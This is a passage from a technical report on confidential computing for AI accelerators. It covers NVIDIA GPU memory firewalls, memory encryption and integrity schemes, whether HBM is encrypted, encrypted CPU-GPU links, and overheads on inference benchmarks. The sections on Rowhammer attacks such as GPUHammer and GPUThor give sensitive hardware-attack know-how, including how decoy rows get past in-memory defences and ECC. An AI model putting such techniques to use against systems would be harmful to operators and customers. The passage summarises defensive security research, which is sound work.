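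The protected memory, called the compute protected region, takes up most of the GPU's memory. Firewalls block access to it from the host over PCIe and from other GPUs over NVLink. The data inside is unencrypted, so the cores can work on it at full speed. Once a core has accessed this region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the region causes a fault. This prevents even a malicious GPU program from copying the customer's prompts directly into memory that the host can read.

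The copy engines move data in and out of the protected region, encrypting everything that leaves and decrypting and checking everything that enters. When the GPU starts, the GSP and the driver agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different units and directions of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100, 32 of them for the copy engines.

Another firewall, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler, covers the control registers. The host can normally read and write these registers through BAR0, a 16-megabyte range of addresses. With protection on, the firewall hides all but a few registers that the operator needs to manage the card.

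NVIDIA also disables or limits the interfaces engineers use to debug and manage the hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU disables JTAG, a standard port for debugging electronics. It also restricts the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians manage a server remotely. This controller normally has access to almost everything in the machine, but a protected GPU gives it only anonymous information about the card's health.

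Performance counters are also turned off. They measure how the chip behaves while a program runs, and an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. Developers need the counters to make their programs faster, so NVIDIA provides a separate mode, DevTools, that keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and a customer who doesn't check it could send real data to a machine set up for debugging.

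The GPU won't run the customer's programs until software in the virtual machine has checked the attestation report and marked the GPU as ready. When the customer finishes, a reset deletes the keys and erases the memory before the host can access it again. If the firmware works correctly, this reset prevents old data from being exposed, as it was on earlier GPUs.

### A test of the register firewall

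Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested the register firewall on an H100. Their program acted as an attacker on the host and read the whole BAR0 range four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with protection off and then on.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
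| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With protection on, 1,042 fields returned a value, compared with roughly 333,000 with it off. This is good evidence that the firewall exists and hides nearly everything an operator could otherwise read. Before the test, outsiders had to rely mostly on NVIDIA's claims about it.

But the percentages aren't a security score. A zero may mean that the firewall blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker can't easily tell whether a field is protected or unused. The same ambiguity affects anyone trying to verify the firewall. The scan also tested only reads. A register that returns zero when read could in principle still accept writes, and an attacker who could write to a register might do more damage than one who could read it.

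The 1,042 exposed fields may be harmless. The operator must be able to read some registers to manage the card, and a temperature reading would reveal much less than the address of a customer's data. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do, so Gu and colleagues could not tell which fields were risky. They asked NVIDIA to explain each exposed register's purpose and why the host needs it.

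Gu and colleagues found one case where an exposed register reveals something about the customer's program. When a GPU program makes certain memory errors, the GPU puts an encrypted record in a buffer and updates a pointer to it. The host can read that pointer through BAR0 and so learn that an error has occurred, though not what the record contains. The researchers rated the risk as low because such errors are rare. But the example shows that a register left readable can still depend on the workload, and a single scan can't show which of the other values change as a program runs.

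The result also comes from one GPU model running one firmware version. A later update could expose more registers or fewer, and Blackwell and Rubin would need their own scans. Anyone with administrator access to a suitable machine could repeat the test fairly easily, so it is a useful check even though it can't prove that the firewall is sound.

### Sharing one chip among customers

Giving each customer a whole GPU is simple but can be wasteful. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and a small company may not have enough users to keep the rest of the chip busy. Cloud companies would like to rent out the spare capacity, but then the GPU has to protect customers from one another as well as from the operator.

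Most of the academic designs tried to isolate workloads that share a GPU. Graviton's ownership table exists largely because several customers may have data on the GPU at once. HIX gives each user a separate key and address space, and the GPU switches between them. Switching was slow on the prototype's old card. HIX performed about 45% worse than an unprotected system when each had two simultaneous users, and about 40% worse when each had four. Honeycomb lets applications that don't trust one another run side by side, since its validator has already checked that none of them can interfere with the others. They can also exchange unencrypted data inside the GPU, which in Honeycomb's tests was up to 529 times faster than sending it through an encrypted buffer on the host.

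NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100, divides a chip into instances that each get their own share of the cores, memory and cache. This separates programs more strongly than having them take turns on the chip. But in 2023, Zhang and colleagues (cited by Gu and colleagues) reverse-engineered the small caches in which the GPU keeps recent address translations and found problems with MIG's isolation. Other researchers have used shared GPU caches to spy on programs running at the same time. Such attacks generally require the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and an operator who rents out part of a chip would give customers that access.

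Combining MIG with confidential computing would mean giving each instance its own protected memory, keys and attestation. NVIDIA described such a scheme in a patent application published in 2023. But in August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur's guide listed only NVIDIA modes that assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine could have one GPU or several, up to eight on Blackwell, but two virtual machines could not share a GPU.

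This rule prevents a class of attacks by neighbours and is probably the right choice for a company protecting valuable weights, but it doesn't separate users of the same AI service. A provider of private inference typically runs one model in one TEE and answers many users at once, so their prompts share a protected region. The GPU treats all the prompts as one customer's, and only the model-serving software keeps the users' conversations apart. A flaw in that software, like the one an attacker exploited at NEAR AI in 2026, could expose every conversation even if the GPU's isolation worked perfectly.

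## Protecting the accelerator's memory

The firewalls in NVIDIA's Hopper design stop the host's software from reading the GPU's protected memory, but they don't protect the memory chips. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is on separate chips beside the processor, so someone who tapped the wires connecting them to the processor, or found a way to disturb the stored bits, would bypass the firewalls. CPU designers faced the same problem with ordinary memory modules and used cryptography to provide three guarantees.

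Secrecy means that someone who reads the memory learns nothing about the data in it. Integrity means that the processor detects if anyone has changed the data. Freshness means that the processor also detects if someone has replaced the data with an older copy that was once valid. Without freshness, an attacker could restore a password that its owner had already changed.

### Counters, tags and trees

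Many secure processors encrypt memory in counter mode. *GuardNN*, a 2020 design for a secure AI accelerator, describes the usual scheme. Each block of memory has a version number that goes up by one whenever the processor writes to the block. The processor feeds the block's address and version number into the AES cipher with a secret key *K*, which produces a string of random-looking bits. It then combines this string with the data by XOR, an operation that flips a bit of the data wherever the string has a one:

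ciphertext = data ⊕ AES_K(address, version)

The processor can compute the string while it waits for the data to arrive, so decryption adds little delay. A version number must never repeat at the same address, because an attacker could then XOR the two ciphertexts, which would cancel the strings and leave the XOR of the two pieces of data.

Counter mode doesn't protect integrity, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. The processor therefore uses a secret key to compute a tag from each block's data, address and version number, and stores the tag with the block. An attacker without the key can't produce the right tag for altered data. Including the address also prevents the attacker from moving a valid block to another address.

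Freshness is harder to guarantee because there are too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so they sit in the same exposed memory as the data. An attacker can record a block, its tag and its version number, then put all three back later, and they will match. To prevent this, the processor builds a hash tree. It computes a hash for each group of, say, eight version numbers, then a hash for each group of eight hashes, and so on until one value, the root, remains. The root stays on the chip. Restoring an old version number would change the hashes above it, so they would no longer match the root.

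The first version of Intel's SGX did all of this, and the bookkeeping took up roughly a quarter of its 128 megabytes of reserved memory. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and the current server version of SGX have no hash tree and no version number for each block. The missing version numbers cause the repeated ciphertexts that TEE.Fail exploited. TDX can store a 28-bit tag for each block in spare error-correction bits, which detects tampering but not replay. SEV-SNP has no tags and relies on its table of page owners instead. An accelerator that offered all three guarantees against a physical attacker would therefore protect its memory more fully than its host CPU does.

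### The cost on an accelerator

Suppose an accelerator has 192 gigabytes of HBM, roughly as much as NVIDIA's B200, and protects it as three billion blocks of 64 bytes each. An 8-byte tag for each block takes 24 gigabytes in total. Version numbers of the same size take another 24, and a tree with eight branches at each level adds about 3.4. The total is around 51 gigabytes, more than a quarter of the memory, although designers can reduce it by packing version numbers more tightly.

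The extra traffic may matter more than the lost space. A language model reads its weights from memory to generate each token, and memory speed usually limits how fast it can produce text. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each must read 140 gigabytes per token. At the B200's eight terabytes a second, this takes about 17.5 milliseconds, so one conversation gets at most 57 tokens a second. Reading the tags, version numbers and tree adds 27% to the traffic and lowers that limit to about 45 tokens a second. This assumes the chip reads memory in order and uses everything it fetches. With scattered reads, a single 64-byte block could require separate fetches for its tag, its version number and several levels of the tree.

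Similar overhead occurs on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card. The card can reserve about 6% of its memory for error-correcting codes (ECC), half as much as the tags alone take up in the example. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found in *GPUHammer* that turning ECC on reduced the card's memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs run 3 to 10% slower.

*Technical Options for Flexical Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates, to an order of magnitude, that encrypting all HBM traffic on an H100 would take about 11% of the chip's power. Dedicated AES circuits would add almost no delay, and similar ones are common in network cards and solid-state drives, though these usually handle much less data. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights in GPU memory, calls the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive. That is probably too strong for encryption alone, since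 NVIDIA already encrypts the memory traffic of one of its fast Blackwell cards. Protecting integrity and freshness adds more overhead than encryption does.

### Using the regularity of neural networks

A CPU can't predict which block a program will write next, so it must record a version number for every block. A neural network's memory accesses are much more regular. The chip writes the weights once, when it loads the model, and only reads them during inference, so one version number can cover them all. Each layer writes its results in a known order, and the next layer reads them.

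*MGX* (2020) uses this regularity to avoid storing version numbers in memory. The accelerator computes each version number from its own state, such as its progress through the network. An attacker can't replay a version number that isn't in memory, so the design needs no tree. It also uses one tag for each large block of data. With a tag for every four kilobytes, the 24 gigabytes of tags in the earlier example would shrink to 375 megabytes. Tests based on ChaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from the chip maker Xilinx, showed almost no slowdown or extra memory traffic. In the version published in 2022, the overhead for neural networks was 4%, compared with 28% for conventional protection.

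*GuardNN* also adapts the protection to the way the accelerator moves data. Its prototype, on a reprogrammable chip, ran inference about 3% slower with encryption. TNPU, a 2022 design, keeps its version numbers in a table in the host CPU's secure memory, according to *Seculator* (2022), a competing design. The table has entries for whole tensors, the arrays that hold a layer's weights or results, so it is small enough for a conventional hash tree to protect with little overhead.

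These designs differ in how much data each tag covers. Large blocks need fewer tags, but the chip must read a whole block to check its tag, even when it needs only part of the data. *Seculator* criticises a variant of GuardNN with 512-byte blocks for forcing each layer to read data in the order in which the previous layer wrote it. That restriction is impractical for modern image networks, whose access patterns change from layer to layer.

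Securator instead combines all the tags in a layer into one by XOR, as *SeDA* (2025) explains. SeDA uses tags for blocks, layers and the whole model. A layer's tag takes almost no space, but the chip can verify the data only after reading the whole layer, so it must hold back any output until then. SeDA also saves circuitry by XORing one AES result with keys that AES produces internally, which yields several encryption strings. If those keys stay the same, the strings within every block differ from one another by the same amounts. Ordinary counter mode avoids this pattern, which an attacker might exploit.

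TensorTEE (2024) protects data one tensor at a time on both the CPU and the accelerator while they train a language model together. This lets the two chips exchange data without decrypting and re-encrypting it on the way. In simulations, training was 2.1% slower than without protection.

These results make it plausible that an AI chip could have all three guarantees with an overhead of a few percent. But they come from simulators and small prototypes, with memory far slower than HBM, and mostly from chips that follow a fixed schedule, whereas a GPU runs whatever program the customer supplies. An inference service also keeps KV caches for many conversations, divides them into small pages, and reuses those pages as conversations end. The service could give each page a version number, but then the software that manages the numbers would have to be trusted, because repeating one breaks the encryption.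 The approach probably suits chips built only for neural networks better than it suits GPUs.

### Does NVIDIA encrypt its HBM?

Sources disagree about which NVIDIA chips encrypt their memory, partly because "protected" and "encrypted" are easy to confuse. The evidence supports the following picture for confidential computing mode:

| Chip | Memory | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | HBM, inside the package | No |
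| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM, inside the package | Probably not |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | GDDR7, outside the package | Yes |
| Rubin | HBM4, inside the package | Unclear |

NVIDIA leaves the HBM in its Hopper GPUs unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers, which sit on a connection and record the data passing through it.

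Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a close relative of the B200, introduced HBM encryption, but this was untested because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* describes the HBM of both Hopper and Blackwell as access-controlled but unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes data in the B200's memory as encrypted, but it measures speed and doesn't check any security property. Its detailed list of what the system encrypts covers PCIe, GPU commands and NVLink, but not HBM.

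NVIDIA's documents suggest that its GPUs do not encrypt HBM. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory, but does not say this in the entry for the B200. This fits a policy of encrypting whatever leaves the package, because the RTX card's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where an interposer could reach them. In their technical guide, Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU but do not mention HBM.

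*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that the B200 sets aside a fixed 700 megabytes of memory in confidential mode. That is far too little for an 8-byte tag on every 64-byte block, so the chip almost certainly doesn't protect integrity by storing such tags in its ordinary memory. It could still encrypt that memory without tags, which would take up no extra space.

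The descriptions of Rubin don't make clear whether it encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says a Rubin rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but access control alone could do that. VentureBeat wrote that Rubin encrypts "every bus", but didn't say whether this includes the wires to the HBM. Encrypting the HBM would also be harder on Rubin than on the H100 because there is more data to encrypt each second. According to NVIDIA, each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 and can read it at up to 22 terabytes a second, about seven times the speed of the H100.

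### Is the package enough?

The argument for leaving HBM unencrypted is that it is hard to reach. Unlike an ordinary memory module, an HBM stack has no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer. Each of the H100's five stacks connects to the processor through more than a thousand tiny data wires inside a sealed package. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker would have to open the package and probe through dense layers of wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip. They and NVIDIA treat such attacks as out of scope, and Graviton's designers made the same assumption in 2018.

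This argument works well for private prompts, because a dishonest seller of cheap inference is unlikely to risk an expensive GPU and pay for a laboratory to open it in just to read one customer's conversations. It is much weaker for the weights of a frontier model. An attacker with the billion-dollar budget that Thiergart and colleagues assume could ruin hundreds of chips for practice, and wouldn't have to tap every wire at once. The same weights cross the same wires many times a second for weeks, so someone who could read a few wires at a time might eventually piece together the whole model. Encryption would make such a recording useless without the key. Secrecy alone would be enough, and it adds the least overhead of the three guarantees.

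### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The package doesn't protect against attacks from software running on the GPU. Memory cells store bits as small electric charges that leak away, so the memory must refresh each row of cells every few tens of milliseconds. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so often between refreshes that bits in a neighbouring row flip. The program reads only memory it is allowed to use, so access control doesn't stop it.

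Researchers had known about Rowhammer on CPUs for more than a decade, but GPUs were harder to attack. GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to respond, roughly four times as long as a CPU's, so a single thread can't read rows fast enough to flip bits. In 2025, Lin and colleagues raised the rate about fivefold by running many threads in parallel. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000. Changing the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight from zero to one can make the weight 65,536 times larger. A single flip of this kind cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%.

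GPUHammer required ECC to be off, as did GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, three attacks from 2026. These three targeted the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. By changing an address in a page table, an attacker could read and write other programs' memory on the GPU and then take over the host. Unlike GPUBreach, GeForge and GDDRHammer worked only if the host had switched off its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

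NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, which corrects one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two. This was a reasonable defence while flips were rare. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more of them, as their comparison of attacks on the A6000 shows:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Defeats ECC? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No |
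| GDDRHammer | 758 | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes |

The counts for the older attacks come from the papers that describe them, and individual cards vary, but these differences can't explain so large an increase.

The difference came from a closer study of the memory's built-in defence, which detects rows that a program reads unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. Attackers also read decoy rows so that the defence refreshes the wrong neighbours. Earlier attacks read each decoy about as often as the rows next to the target. Lin and colleagues discovered that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, so they could concentrate on the rows next to the target and add decoys just before it acted. They read those rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

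With so many flips, some fell close enough together to defeat ECC. Across four card models, the researchers found 387 double flips, which ECC detects but can't correct, and two triple flips, which can slip past it. An attacker could use even the detected errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards. On an A6000 with ECC on, after four days of preparation, the attack took less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory, and from there the host. With a triple flip, it worked even with the IOMMU on.

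All of these successes were on GDDR6. GPUThor caused flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on newer cards with GDDR6, on a card with GDDR6X, or on the A30, which has HBM2. GPUHammer had also failed on an A100 with HBM2e. The failures on HBM are mildly reassuring for the large AI accelerators, which all use it, but they aren't strong evidence that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues suggested that the A100 might have a different defence from the one their patterns were designed to bypass. Its HBM also corrects single errors inside the memory chip, which could hide flips from the researchers.

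Laboratory tests show HBM cells can be disturbed. *ColumnDisturb* (2025), a study of a related effect, found it in all four HBM2 chips tested. In one test, repeated access caused 2.43 times as many bit flips as leaving the memory idle. But the memory went without a refresh for four seconds, many times longer than in normal use, so this isn't a practical attack. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer covers several GPU generations that may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

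NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the simplest version of these attacks because it doesn't let customers share a GPU. The remaining danger is hostile code inside the customer's own virtual machine. Such code might get in through a flaw in the model-serving software or through an AI agent that the service allows to run programs on the GPU. GPUThor's takeover of the host began in a similar situation, from an ordinary program on a card with no other customers.

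Encrypting HBM wouldn't necessarily prevent bit-flip attacks. In counter mode, flipping a bit in memory flips the corresponding bit in the decrypted weight, so the attack on the image classifier would still work. A cryptographic tag would detect the change. ECC is a weaker substitute because it is designed for random errors, and an attacker can search for combinations of flips that it handles incorrectly.

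## The link between the CPU and the accelerator

A confidential virtual machine's memory and a GPU's protected memory exchange data over PCIe, which neither protection covers. Anyone who can open the server can record this traffic with a bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment. By 2021, researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic, as Gu and colleagues note.

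The CPU's own protections also limit the GPU's access to data. A device normally reads the host's memory directly, without involving the CPU. With a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor could exploit this by telling a device to copy a private page. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that AMD's servers therefore check each device's requests against the same table of page owners that restricts the hypervisor. As a result, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory even when the customer wants it to.

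### Following one block of data

Before the virtual machine sends model weights to the GPU, the two sides need a shared secret. When NVIDIA's driver starts inside the virtual machine, it opens a session with the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, using an industry protocol called SPDM. The two sides then perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each picks a random number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each side combines the value it receives with its own random number to get the same secret, which an eavesdropper who saw both values can't feasibly work out. The driver also needs evidence that it is talking to a genuine GPU, which attestation provides.

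Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines gets four keys derived from this secret. Two are for ordinary applications and two are for the operating system's kernel, with a separate key for each direction. The keys last only as long as the session. NVIDIA (2025) warns in an operations guide that if the driver shuts down while the GPU is idle, the keys are lost, and the GPU must reset and erase its memory before it can establish new ones. Operators avoid this by keeping the driver loaded.

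Software in the virtual machine then encrypts the weights with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key *K*. AES-GCM joins counter mode, which many secure processors use for memory, to an authentication tag. In simplified form:

ciphertext block *i* = data block *i* ⊕ AES_K(IV, *i*)

tag = T_K(IV, ciphertext)

Here *T* is a function that only someone with the key can compute, and IV is the initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. The IV needn't be secret but, like the version numbers in memory encryption, it must never repeat under the same key. A repeat would weaken the encryption and could help an attacker forge tags.

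The software places the ciphertext and the tag in a bounce buffer, a part of the virtual machine's memory that the software shares with devices and the host. The host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the data over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region. Results return by the same route.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by researchers at the vendor Confidential.ai, reports measurements of data transfers from a B200 to the CPU. While the GPU sent 8.25 gibibytes, the encryption library in the virtual machine made 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. Each call averaged about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. These figures are good evidence that bulk data crosses the link encrypted.

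The changing IVs also prevent replay. Both ends of a channel add one to the IV for each message. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver uses its own count and ignores any IV sent with the message. If the host records message 7 and sends it again in place of message 12, the GPU checks it with the twelfth IV, but the tag was computed with the seventh, so the check fails. Messages that arrive out of order fail in the same way.

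Channels on the same copy engine share keys but keep separate counts, so the design must also prevent two channels from using the same IV. NVIDIA's software replaces a key automatically before its IVs run out.

### Six data paths on an H100

Besides transferring weights, the driver uses the link to send commands to the GPU, receive error reports, move pages of memory back and forth and tell the GPU to erase data that is no longer needed. Most of these mechanisms are older than confidential computing, and each has its own format, so NVIDIA had to protect them separately.

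Gu and colleagues identified six such paths and looked for anything the host could read or change. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could.

| Path | What NVIDIA protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions |
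| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that hints at size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Page-moving commands (encrypted), set-up commands (signed) | Text of set-up commands, their queue and completion signals |
| Memory erasure | Integrity of commands (signed) | Text of commands, completion signals |
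| CUDA programs and data | Unknown | Unknown |

On the first path, the exposed headers let the host see when the driver issues a command, and a command's length sometimes reveals its type. The host can also alter the markers that show which command comes next. Gu and colleagues think this could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which they count as a possible partial loss of integrity, but they don't report carrying out such an attack. If the command channel uses rolling IVs like those on the copy engines, the GPU should reject a repeated or misplaced command, and the attack would mostly cause a crash, which an operator can already do by cutting the power.

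Gu and colleagues found the timing signal by logging all 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) through the GSP during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because invoking the GSP took longer than moving the data. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone watching the command channel could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, though Gu and colleagues did not show that this reveals anything about a prompt or a model. They recommend making every request take the same time or adding random delays.

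Unified virtual memory lets CPU and GPU programs share one set of addresses, while the driver moves pages to where they are needed. To protect this memory, the driver uses a channel to SEC2, the GPU's security processor, to set up 16 pairs of additional channels. These channels keep their queues inside protected memory or encrypt what they place outside it. The original channel is weaker because its queue is in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. An attacker could try to point the channel at a different set of commands, but SEC2 checks each command's signature and should refuse to run them.

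Memory erasure has a similar weakness, because SEC2 can decrypt but can't encrypt. When an erasure finishes, SEC2 sends back an unprotected signal, which the host could forge. In principle, the driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. The damage would probably be limited, since the whole GPU belongs to one customer until a reset erases it. NVIDIA has since given this channel its own encryption key, which the driver doesn't yet use. Gu and colleagues take the new key as a hint that better protection may follow.

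The sixth path matters most because it carries the prompts, the weights and the programs that process them. It is managed by CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on GPUs, and the relevant software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA request keys from the driver for SEC2 and the copy engines, and could intercept its calls to the encryption library, but they could not see most of its work. They call their account of how it protects a program's arguments and launch settings "reasoned speculation". The decryption calls counted on the B200 help confirm the route that bulk data takes, but not how CUDA handles these smaller items.

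None of the findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. The researchers reported all of them to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper doesn't mention a reply. They tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series. Benchmarks in 2026 used version 595, so NVIDIA may have changed some of these paths since the tests.

### Direct access with TDISP and IDE

Bounce buffers are a workaround for devices that the CPU doesn't trust. Two PCIe standards can make the GPU trusted instead. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the packets on the link, using hardware at both ends. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) sets out how a confidential virtual machine admits a device and what the device may do afterwards.

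To admit a GPU, a trusted component on the CPU side again uses SPDM, this time to request the GPU's identity and firmware measurements. It checks them against its policy and passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO or Trusted I/O. In TDX Connect, a marker bit in each encrypted packet identifies the packet as trusted traffic.

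This removes the bounce buffer, the extra copying through it, and the software encryption. It should also protect most of the metadata that Gu and colleagues found exposed, because command queues could move into private memory and the hardware would encrypt everything that crossed the link. Programmers would no longer have to decide which data to protect on each path.

The disadvantage of direct access is that the virtual machine has to trust the GPU more. A GPU running malicious firmware can read only what the virtual machine sends it when they use bounce buffers, but with direct access it could read or change private memory that the customer never meant to share. A mistake in checking the GPU's identity would therefore do more harm. TDISP also needs support from the CPU, the GPU and their software, and any PCIe switch between the two chips must be able to pass IDE traffic.

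By the end of 2026 these pieces existed separately, but customers apparently could not use them together on an NVIDIA GPU. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU and driver, but elsewhere in the same guide they described it as a future feature. NVIDIA's release notes from that month list bounce buffers for every single-GPU mode on both Hopper and Blackwell. According to Gu and colleagues, the notes for the later 590 driver still listed only bounce buffers.

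Linux support also came late. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, was the first to support PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. In June, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) reported that NVIDIA had yet to support either Intel's or AMD's version, and the B200 tests of the same month, on driver 595, still used bounce buffers. *CVM-Store* (2026), an October paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, describes TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available". AMD's current server processors support it, but without a matching GPU driver, customers still get bounce buffers.

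### The cost on a single accelerator

Encrypting the link slows large transfers and adds a roughly fixed delay each time the CPU sends work to the GPU. Once an AI service has loaded its model, the delay usually matters more.

A language model generates text one step at a time, and each step consists of many small GPU programs called kernels. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how long the CPU took to submit one kernel to a B200. Confidential mode raised this from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. With a 9-billion-weight model and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, each step needed about 185 submissions. The delays added about 2.3 milliseconds per step, raising the total from 4.5 to 6.8, so the GPU produced a third fewer tokens per second. Encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time.

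This delay matters less in longer steps, because confidential mode doesn't slow the arithmetic inside the GPU. A step might take 50 milliseconds if the model were larger or the GPU were answering more users at once. With the same 185 submissions, the extra 2.3 milliseconds would slow that step by less than 5%. The serving software can also reduce the slowdown by recording a whole step in advance and submitting it as one unit, called a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

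Published measurements vary widely, mostly for these reasons. The table shows the throughput loss each study measured relative to an unprotected system. Two studies express this loss differently, so their figures are converted here.

| Study | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | About zero |
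| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26–39% |
| Confidential.ai, standard software | B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Confidential.ai, patched software | B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Under 1% in most tests |
| NVIDIA | Several B300s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |

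*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the inference provider Phala, is the source of the often-quoted performance losses of under 7% for a small model and near zero for a large one. The study compared vLLM's performance on real chat prompts with confidential mode on and off. The small model lost 6.9% with one conversation at a time and 3.2% with as many requests as the GPU could handle. Losses were higher on the newer H200, at 8.8% for the small model and 2.3% for the large one.

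The near-zero overhead for the model with 70 billion weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model ran slowly enough to hide almost any delay. The researchers compressed it to four bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it then produced only 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds. That H100 can read 35 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 9 milliseconds, which would allow roughly 110 tokens a second. The patched B200 test is better evidence that a large model on one GPU can run with very little overhead.

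Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found higher overheads on a rented Google Cloud machine. They sent Mistral ten requests a second and Qwen3 five, then repeated the comparison with a fixed number of requests always in progress. The gap appeared in both tests. Qwen3, the larger model, lost more performance, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But this version of Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. It probably does less arithmetic per token than Mistral, so less of the delay overlaps with computation. Wang and colleagues didn't profile the system to find the cause. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar machines.

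An administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage applications, may be able to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. EnclaveX, a system by Schambach and colleagues, therefore attests each application separately and releases decryption keys only to the application itself. This added no measurable time to inference and about 15 milliseconds to an attestation that already took 1.2 seconds.

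Schambach and colleagues report that confidential mode itself had a throughput overhead of 62.8% for the smallest batches, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64 requests. These percentages seem to be relative to the protected system's speed. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long, but the delay between tokens rose by at most 74%. The actual loss was therefore probably between 26% and 39%, close to what Confidential.ai measured with standard software. Schambach and colleagues also used a fast 8-bit version of the model, with only 128 tokens in each prompt and answer, so the GPU had little work to hide the delay.

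Much of the remaining overhead is a software problem. After each step, the serving program copies the new token back to the CPU, normally while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, waited for this copy to finish, which left the GPU idle. A patch moved the copy to a separate worker. The result of under 1% comes from a model nine times larger than the one that lost up to 39%, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the patch's effect. But Confidential.ai reports that the patch cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds on one GPU, which matched the unprotected speed. Even with the patch, one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%.

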